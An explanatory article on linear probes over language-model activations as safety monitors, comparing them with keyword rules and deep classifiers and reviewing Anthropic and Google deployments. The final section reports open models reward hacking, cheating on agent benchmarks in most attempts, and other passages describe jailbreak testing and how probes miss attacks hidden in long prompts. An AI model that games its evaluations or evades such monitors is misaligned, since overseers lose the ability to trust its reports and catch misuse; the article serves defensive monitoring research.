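# Linear probes on model activations compared with hand-written rules and deep classifiers: what can be verified

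## Three kinds of detector, and what it means to verify one

A linear probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a text. The probe takes a weighted sum of one such list to estimate whether the text has some property, for instance whether the user wants help with a crime. AI companies use probes to detect misuse of their models, and researchers are testing whether probes can detect deception by the models themselves. The other two kinds of detector work on the text itself. A hand-written rule is a condition that a person states in readable terms, such as a list of forbidden words. A deep classifier is a separate multi-layer network, often a second language model, trained or instructed to label text as harmful or harmless.

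A linear probe falls between a hand-written rule and a deep classifier. Its decision procedure is one line of arithmetic, which anyone can check, as with a rule. But the numbers in that line come from a network with billions of parameters, and no labels show what they represent. Whether a probe is more verifiable than a deep classifier, or only moves the opaque part to an earlier step, depends on what "verify" means and on how each detector gets from a text to a verdict.

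### From text to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps work by addition. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

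$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here h_ℓ is the token's vector after layer ℓ, and each Δ is what one step adds to it. The model converts the vector from the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

The activation, written h from here on, is this vector at one layer for one token. Its length depends on the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) covers four open models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. A 200-token request produces 8,000 activations in a model with 40 layers, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which to use.

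By the model's middle layers, the activation at the last word of a request can reflect the topic, language and tone of the whole request, and perhaps what the user wants. A property that the model has learned to represent in this way is called a feature. The architecture gives no reason to expect each feature to have its own entry in the activation's list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that rotating the whole activation space, and rotating the model's matrices to match, would change the numbers in every entry but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. So a single entry has no fixed meaning. A feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many entries. There are probably also more features than entries, so the directions have to overlap. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis,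 and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. If the model's average activations over many texts about cats are [0.8, 0, 0.35], that vector is a candidate for the cat direction. It is only a candidate because the average depends on the choice of texts, and the model might represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats in metaphors along different directions.

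### One request, three detectors

Suppose a chatbot receives two requests. The first is for an email in the name of a bank's IT desk that gets employees to type their passwords into a linked page. The second is for a sample phishing email for a course that teaches employees to spot them, so only the first is an attack.

A simple hand-written rule might flag any request that contains the word "phishing" or "malware". It takes in characters and returns yes or no. It misses the bank email, because an attacker doesn't need to use either word, and it flags the course. Adding a line that flags requests mentioning both a password and a link would catch the bank email, but it would also flag requests for ordinary password-reset notices.

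A deep classifier takes in the same text. It can be an existing model given instructions or a model trained for the job. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) attaches each request to a fixed detection prompt, gives both to one of Google's Gemini models and extracts a verdict from the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A good deep classifier would probably judge both emails correctly, since it can take account of context and paraphrase, but nobody could work that out by reading its weights. The prompted version has a readable instruction, but the process that applies it is as opaque as in the fine-tuned version.

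The linear probe takes in an activation, which the chatbot has to compute anyway in order to answer. The score is

$$s = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

where d is the number of entries in h, w is the weight vector with one weight per entry, and b is a constant offset. A computer finds w and b by fitting them to examples that people have labelled. The probe fires when s passes a threshold.

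This example uses invented numbers and vectors with three entries instead of four thousand. Let w = (1.0, 2.0, 0.8) and b = −0.5. If the bank email produces h = (0.9, −0.2, 1.5), the score is 0.9 − 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.2. If the course request produces h = (0.4, −0.6, 0.75), the score is 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags the bank email but not the course request. Many probes also pass the score s through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), to estimate a probability, which is about 0.77 for the bank email and 0.33 for the course request.

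Real requests have many tokens, so a probe has to combine them. The simplest probe in Kramár and colleagues averages the scores of all tokens, while Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens and scores the result. For a given set of tokens, both methods give the same score, because the average of weighted sums is the weighted sum of the average. However, a linear probe can detect a property only to the extent that the property lies along a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

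Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers at many layers of image-recognition networks to measure how easily the correct label could be recovered from each one. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take a reading without affecting what they measure. By January 2026, Google DeepMind had put misuse probes into live versions of Gemini, and Anthropic had built one into a safeguard for Claude. Safeguards demand more of a probe than diagnosis does, because high accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), and a safeguard also has to be right about individual requests.

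### Counting the errors

A detector can miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose the toy probe gives four harmful requests scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4, and five harmless requests scores of 0.6, −0.2, −0.7, −1.1 and −1.5.

With the threshold at zero, the probe flags three of the four harmful requests, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, so its false positive rate is 20%. With the threshold at 1, it flags only two of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so recall falls to 50% and the false positive rate to zero.

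AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The two top-scoring harmful requests each outscore all five harmless ones, the one at 0.3 outscores four, and the one at −0.4 outscores three, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

This makes AUROC useful for comparing detectors, but running one also requires a threshold. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in a different collection, OR-Bench. The probes still ranked the OR-Bench prompts considerably better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84,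 but they missed most of the toxic ones because the scores had shifted downwards while the threshold stayed the same.

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones, it flags 10,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used much stricter settings. They set the threshold of their fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

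### What people mean by "verifiable"

To verify a detector is to establish, by a check that others can repeat, that it has some stated property. Arguments about verifiability go wrong mostly because people leave the property unstated. At least three are in play:

- Can a person read the decision procedure?
- Do the inputs to that procedure mean what we think they mean?
- Does the detector fire on the right cases?

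A keyword rule can be easy to inspect and still be inaccurate. Anyone can read the rule about "phishing", and its input is exactly what it appears to be, a string of eight letters, but the rule gets both of the example emails wrong.

For a time, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to output certain personal names, including Brian Hood. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, in a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, traced the block to a hard-coded filter that followed the settlement with Hood in April 2023. Such a filter is very easy to inspect, but it was meant to stop false statements about one man, and matching a name cannot distinguish false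 statements from true ones, or one Brian Hood from another.

An experiment by Tsatsos suggests that lazy rule-writing is not the whole explanation. It compared the probes with a classifier of the same mathematical form that used word counts as inputs, with one fitted weight per word, so each weight has a plain meaning. On XSTest, the word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.68 and the best of several text-only variants reached 0.73, against 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. Since the formula was the same throughout, the gain came from using inputs that nobody can name in place of ones a person can.

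Unlike the probe, the deep classifier takes input that people can read, since it is ordinary text, but it uses a procedure they can't follow. So on a first count, the probe and the deep classifier each fail one of the first two tests, and people have to run experiments to find out whether either one detects the right cases.

That count makes the probe look simpler than it may be, because it depends on where the detector is taken to start. The procedure is a sum if the detector starts at the activation, but if it starts at the user's text, the procedure also includes every layer of the language model below the probe. The detector is then a deep network with a linear last step, which deep classifiers commonly have too. Alain and Bengio describe the whole task of a deep classifier as producing a representation that a linear classifier at the end can use. When the detector is taken to start at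 the text, a probe differs from a deep classifier in that its builders did not train the lower layers for detection and cannot adjust them.

Translating activations into words would help, and natural language autoencoders have made some progress on this. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a description and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) finds the descriptions readable and informative, but they include false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training does not reduce the rate of these claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the more basic objection that a description good enough to rebuild an activation identifies it, as a name identifies a person, but need not explain what the activation does. A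 probe's inputs are therefore now partly readable, but the descriptions are not yet reliable.

### Lipton's and Rudin's criteria

Machine learning researchers were arguing about readable models well before anyone used probes as safeguards, and two papers from that debate supply most of the vocabulary used here. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) challenged the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, and distinguished several things the claim might mean.

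A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. A person can do this for a scorecard with five yes-or-no items but not for a probe with 4,096 weights, because at ten seconds per multiplication, a single token would take more than eleven hours. Lipton applied the same standard to rules, since a rule list can also be too long for a person to work through.

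A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The inputs must therefore be individually interpretable, and Lipton noted that this rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. This condition matters a great deal for probes, because their inputs are activations, which are about as anonymous as features can be. Even with named inputs, Lipton advised caution about weights, because a feature's weight depends on which other features the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

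Lipton's remaining criterion, algorithmic transparency, concerns training, and the probe meets it well. Fitting a linear classifier in the standard way is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and with the usual penalty on large weights there is exactly one best w. Two people with the same activations and labels should therefore arrive at the same probe. There is no such guarantee when training a deep network, including the one that produced the activations.

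*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these distinctions. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) made them stricter by requiring a simulatable model to be decomposable too. By that standard, cutting a probe down to ten weights would not make it simulatable, because the ten inputs would still have no meaning that a person could state.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, focused on what courts and hospitals should use rather than on definitions. Rudin criticized the practice of keeping an opaque model and adding a second model to explain it. Rudin argued that the explanation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, the explanation could replace the original. And if an explanation is right 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users cannot tell which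 cases those are.

Worse, an explanation can predict the original's outputs well and still misdescribe how it works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race contributed to the model's predictions, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a good imitation of COMPAS could use race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin proposed using a readable model from the start. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

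A linear probe's weights are the actual calculation, not a second model approximating it, so the complaint about unfaithful explanations applies to the probe's name but not to its arithmetic. Calling w "the harm direction" is an explanation of what the sum measures, and it can be wrong just as ProPublica's explanation was. A probe that actually responds to alarming phrases will agree with the label "harm" wherever the phrases and the harm occur together.

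Rudin's most quoted claim, that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, applies chiefly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and convictions. A request to a chatbot is not structured data, and the word counts that are easy to extract from it did much worse than activations on XSTest. Rudin was still hopeful about harder domains like computer vision, where designers can build some interpretability into the network itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for doing the same with language models, because there is no reason to expect a model's internal representations to be interpretable unless its designers required them to be. A probe on an ordinary model has to use that model's representations as they are.

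## Building a linear probe detector, from labelled examples to live traffic

Building a linear probe involves collecting labelled examples, choosing which activations to use, fitting the weights, deciding how to combine the scores of many tokens, and setting a threshold. These steps don't change the language model, but they determine what the probe responds to and how often it is wrong. In the two most fully described systems, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they also determine how much of the final detector is still a weighted sum.

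### Collecting examples

Positive examples show what the probe should catch, and negative examples stand for everything else. Real attacks are rare, so builders usually have to make their own positives. In an Anthropic study of cheap detectors from 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had Claude 3.5 models write about 70,000 prompts. Half tried to get information about making biological weapons and half were harmless. The models worked from a "constitution", a document that lists permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. The researchers then varied the prompts, for instance by translating them or putting them into known jailbreak templates. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.)

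This process therefore includes a readable set of rules, but only as instructions for writing the training data. The fitted weights are not guaranteed to implement them.

Negative examples need to be chosen as carefully as positive ones. Kramár and colleagues built probes to catch requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and such requests look a lot like ordinary security work. Cybersecurity experts therefore curated "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without examples like these, a probe could do well in training by flagging any mention of hacking. The training set also included random coding and chat traffic, because that is most of what a live detector will process.

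The examples also need labels. For the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues used labels from a deep classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4 that gave each exchange (a user's request and the model's reply) a probability of being harmful. The linear probe was in effect learning to imitate an opaque network, so anyone auditing how such a probe was made has to audit the classifier too. Yes-or-no labels from the data-generation process worked about as well, so the classifier's labels weren't necessary.

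### How many positives a probe needs

Developers can generate thousands of bioweapons prompts, but they can't do the same for deception by a model, because they may catch it only a few times. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well probes work when trained on few positive examples. The tasks were detecting spam emails with Google's Gemma-2-9b and detecting dishonest answers by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For each task, they compared a training set with equal numbers of positives and negatives against one that added every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

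With one to ten positives, the lopsided set raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five best probe designs. It also raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by about nine percentage points on spam and three on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared. The extra negatives presumably help the probe learn which variation to ignore, and a larger set of positives already comes with enough negatives for that.

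When a training set has far more negatives than positives, the builder has to keep the negatives from dominating the fit. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this by weighting the errors, so that with five positives and 1,750 negatives, an error on a positive counts 350 times as much as an error on a negative.

They also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones would have. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse, probably because the probes were picking up GPT-4o mini's style. Some generated emails were very similar to each other.

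For an easy concept, fewer than ten positive examples can produce a useful ranking, and larger models seem to need fewer. I would not assume the same for deception in general, because spam is an easy concept for a modern model and the researchers kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. Using the lopsided set also lowered recall by about three points when they moved from emails to text messages. Their strictest measure allowed a 1% false positive rate, which is far too high for a detector that screens live traffic.

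### Choosing layers and tokens

Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of the model. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed one layer per model in advance, partly because comparing layers properly requires holding back positive examples, and someone with only three needs them all to train the probe.

The 2026 Anthropic probe joins a token's activations from all layers into one long list and takes a weighted sum. It missed about 1.4% of attacks in recorded jailbreak attempts, and versions with fewer layers did worse. Using all the layers still takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

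Using 46 layers instead of one makes the probe harder to follow by hand. With 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights, a person would need about three weeks to work out the sum for one token, compared with eleven hours for a single layer.

The choice of tokens depends on when the classification is needed. If the probe only has to classify a finished request, the last token is a natural choice, since its activation can reflect the whole text. The 2025 Anthropic study used a "suffix probe", which appends a question about whether the request contains harmful biological information, then scores the activation at the end of that question. In preparing to answer, the model does some of the classification itself. Processing the added words takes more compute. In the study's illustrative figures, a suffix probe uses 3% of the compute needed to run the model, against 0.1% for a plain probe.

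A probe that monitors a reply while the model is still writing it can't use the reply's last token, because that token doesn't exist yet. The probe has to produce a usable score at every point, which affects both how it is fitted and how its scores are combined.

### Fitting the weights

The simplest method is difference of means. The builder averages the activations of the positives, averages those of the negatives, and subtracts:

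$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

In the toy phishing example, with invented three-entry activations, the harmful requests average (0.8, 0, 1.3) and the harmless ones average (0.3, −0.4, 0.7). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives w = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Setting b = −0.795 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. The bank email, with h = (0.9, −0.2, 1.5), scores 0.475, and the course request, with h = (0.4, −0.6, 0.75), scores −0.385.

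This method has nothing to tune, and anyone with the same examples can repeat the calculation exactly. But it ignores how the entries of an activation vary together, which can make the probe fail. Suppose the first entry equals the length of the text, plus 1 if the request is harmful, and the second entry is just the length. If harmful and harmless requests are equally long on average, the means differ only in the first entry, so w = (1, 0) and the score mostly measures length. The weights (1, −1) would cancel the length and separate the two groups perfectly.

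Logistic regression can find weights like these. It picks the w and b that minimize

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where s_i is the probe's score for example i, and y_i is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. An example that the probe confidently gets wrong adds a lot to the sum, and one that it confidently gets right adds almost nothing. The second term, called regularization, penalizes large weights, and the builder sets its strength λ. It matters because a probe with 4,096 weights and 100 examples can usually fit the labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which depend on accidents of those 100 examples.

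Multiplying w by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix can also correct difference of means for entries that vary together. For 4,096 entries, that matrix contains more than 8 million distinct numbers, too many to estimate reliably from a small dataset. Regularized logistic regression is therefore the usual choice for a detector with plenty of data. Difference of means makes more sense for a first look, or where examples are scarce and simple.

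### Combining the scores of many tokens

Averaging over all tokens works badly on long texts because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. If ten tokens of a request score 3 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.96. Taking the highest score instead causes false positives, since one odd token in a harmless text is enough to set off the probe.

An exponential moving average, or EMA, is a compromise. The probe keeps a running score and updates it at each token:

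$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

With α = 0.5, each new running score is the average of the newest token's score and the previous running score. If the running score is at −1 and a single token scores 3, it rises to 1 and then falls back. Four such tokens in a row raise it to 2.75. The probe can then compare the highest running score with a threshold of, say, 2.

Cunningham and colleagues compared these options with dedicated classifiers of several sizes in the 2025 study. They measured AUROC on a logarithmic scale, counting only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because ordinary AUROC depends heavily on performance at false positive rates that no company would accept. The probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the model it protected. The EMA probe had exactly the same weights as the averaging probe,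 but it scored between the classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the protected model, as did the suffix probe. So a large part of a probe's quality can come from a step after the weighted sum.

### Setting the threshold

When positives are scarce, the threshold is easier to set than the weights, because choosing a threshold for a target false positive rate requires only harmless examples. To get a rate of 0.1%, a builder can score 100,000 harmless exchanges and put the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. Recall at that threshold is harder to measure because it requires positives.

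Another way to choose the threshold is to weight each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. The weights make the policy explicit. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, on the reasoning that attacks are very rare.

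The rarity of attacks also limits any single detector. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, the probe in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would catch 90 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms.

But the probe has also cut a million exchanges down to about ten thousand, and a company can afford to run a much better, more expensive detector on those. This arrangement is called a cascade. If the second detector also has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, the cascade ends with 81 hits and 100 false alarms. Nearly half the flags are then correct, and the second detector has run on only 1% of the traffic.

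If the assumption of unrelated mistakes is wrong, for example because both detectors flag the same harmless chemistry questions, the second one will remove far fewer of the false alarms.

The cascade also cannot recover the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed, so builders set the first threshold low. A probe with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would be unusable alone because it would raise 49,995 false alarms. When the same second detector checks the exchanges this probe flags, the cascade catches 88 harmful exchanges and raises about 500 false alarms, and 5% of traffic goes to the second stage.

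Probes suit the first position because the first stage has to run on everything. The cost of a cascade is

$$C = C_1 + f \cdot C_2$$

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that goes on to the second. Since f is small, most of the bill can easily come from C₁. In a cascade of two separate language models that Anthropic tested, the first was about a third the size of the second, about 10% of traffic went on to the second, and the first still accounted for about 77% of the total cost. A probe brings C₁ close to zero.

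In the 2025 study, putting an EMA probe in front of the most compute-intensive classifier cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than that classifier alone because the probe screened out some of its false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues had not tested the cascade against people trying to evade the probe, and they warned that an attacker who gets past a weak first stage also avoids the second.

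### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic ran such a test on Constitutional Classifiers++, the system it described in January 2026. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against misuse for weapons of mass destruction. Its first stage is the all-layer linear probe, which monitors each reply as Claude writes it.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the standard fitting method by averaging the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens before comparing them with the label, so that one stray token could not make a whole exchange look harmful. In live use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

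The second change deals with a mismatch between labels and tokens. A label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two exchanges that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to nerve agents. Their labels differ, so ordinary logistic regression pushes the probability towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore weighted the error at each position by how harmful the probe currently judged it:

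$$L = \sum_t a_t\, \ell(y, \bar{s}_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar{s}_u}}$$

Here s̄_t is the smoothed score at token t, ℓ is the logistic loss and y is the label. If the smoothed scores at four positions are −2, −1, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.6%, 1.7%, 4.6% and 93%. In a harmful exchange, low scores on the opening therefore add almost nothing to the loss, as long as the probe gives later tokens high scores. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the worst false alarm, which is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

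Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. Both affect only how the builder finds w, so the finished probe still takes a weighted sum at each token and then a running average.

The comparison with deep classifiers used about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack Claude, none of whom had contributed to the training data. With every detector set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe missed fewer attacks than a small language model trained for the job and almost matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

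Averaging the probe's score with Haiku's gave the best result. Their rankings of the attack attempts were less correlated than those of a pair of external classifiers, which suggests that they were responding to different signals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plainer account of the same system, describes the probe and the classifier as each detecting things the other can't. The lower correlation is consistent with that description, but it does not identify what the probe detects.

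In the final system, an exchange goes to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier when the probe's score passes a threshold. The verdict then depends on both:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

So a linear probe can let an exchange through by itself, but every refusal also involves a deep classifier. Explaining a particular refusal therefore requires explaining Haiku's part in it too.

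Anthropic ran the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a "shadow deployment", in which the system classified exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the example above, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

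The researchers compared four designs, with the cost of the older one set to 100:

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
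| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% refusal rate reported for its original 2025 system. The older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in this comparison, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

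In an estimated 1,736 hours of attack testing, the testers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found no attack that worked on all eight. This is the lowest rate in the table, but it is based on a single vulnerability. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. There is no real evidence that the rate differs from those of the two intermediate designs. The bounty program also found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the cascade without a probe, but expert testers outside the program later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

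Together, the figures support the claim that a linear probe can take over most of a deep classifier's work without making the system noticeably easier to beat. They are weaker evidence that the probe made the system harder to beat.

### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's study, also from January 2026, is less encouraging about linear probes. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on short prompts and tested them on attacks within very long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code from public repositories. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts.

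With an exponential moving average (EMA), the same linear probe missed only 1.7% of harmful long prompts, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. In a prompt of nearly a million tokens, even a rare run of high scores is likely to occur somewhere.

The team then tried nonlinear designs. In an attention probe, a small neural network first transforms each token's activation h into a new vector y. The probe then uses y to compute a value v, which acts as the token's score, and an importance, which determines how much that score counts in the average. Unlike a plain average, this weighted average can concentrate on the few tokens that matter.

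The attention probe still fails on long inputs, because its token weights must add up to one. If a harmful token gets 400 times the weight of each ordinary token, it accounts for about 45% of the average in a 500-token prompt, but only 0.04% in a 900,000-token prompt. The probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

Two of the new designs replace the overall average. MultiMax has several "heads", each with its own way of scoring tokens, and adds up the single highest score from each head. The rolling attention probe, which the team selected for further work, slides a window of ten tokens along the text, computes the attention-weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest result:

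$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where α_j is the importance of token j and v_j its value. However long the prompt is, a harmful phrase only competes with its neighbors.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It generated about 2,500 probe designs and rediscovered something like MultiMax. The last of them used complicated gating, and source code like that is much harder to understand than a linear probe's one line of arithmetic.

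The table gives error rates for some of these detectors. The last column is a weighted error over all the test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn chats flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
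| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

The best new probes had less than half the weighted error of the plain linear probe. They did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had a weighted error of 3.71%, and came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They still missed a quarter to a third of multi-turn attacks. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much to train.

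The more accurate designs lack some of the properties that made linear probes attractive for verification. Because of the small network and the attention step, no single list of weights describes what the detector does to an activation. Training is also no longer guaranteed to find a single best answer. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, so two teams with the same data could well end up with different probes. The starting point mattered much less than the design, but results still varied substantially between runs.

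It isn't clear that a detector has to give up linearity to be this accurate. The new designs add a neural network at each token and also change how scores are combined, and the main comparison does not separate the two effects. Anthropic's linear probe used all layers and a better loss, neither of which the Gemini study tried, and it came close to a good deep classifier. But Anthropic cut its test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so it never tested its probe on the longer inputs where the Gemini linear probes failed. The studies also covered different subjects, and cyberattacks may be harder to tell from legitimate work than weapons questions are.

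Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, has two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When about 8% of cases were deferred to a model such as Flash, the weighted error was lower than either detector achieved alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain. These findings informed the misuse probes that Google put into Gemini.

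### Getting at the activations

The cost comparisons assume that the activations are available to the probe. The model computes them, but the inference server, the software that runs the model for users, normally discards them straight away. To collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, engineers at the interpretability company Goodfire had to modify the server. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes adding the collection step while changing as little of the optimized code as possible. An outsider who can only send text to a company's model and read the replies cannot run the company's probe.

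Goodfire has since applied probes to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by cheating. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports that three leading open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their attempts at common benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers found a direction associated with cheating by taking a difference of means over simple, synthetic code examples. Their probes caught cases that a language model missed when it read the models' written reasoning. Goodfire proposes using such probes to pause training runs while cheating is happening and to find the broken tasks that encourage it.

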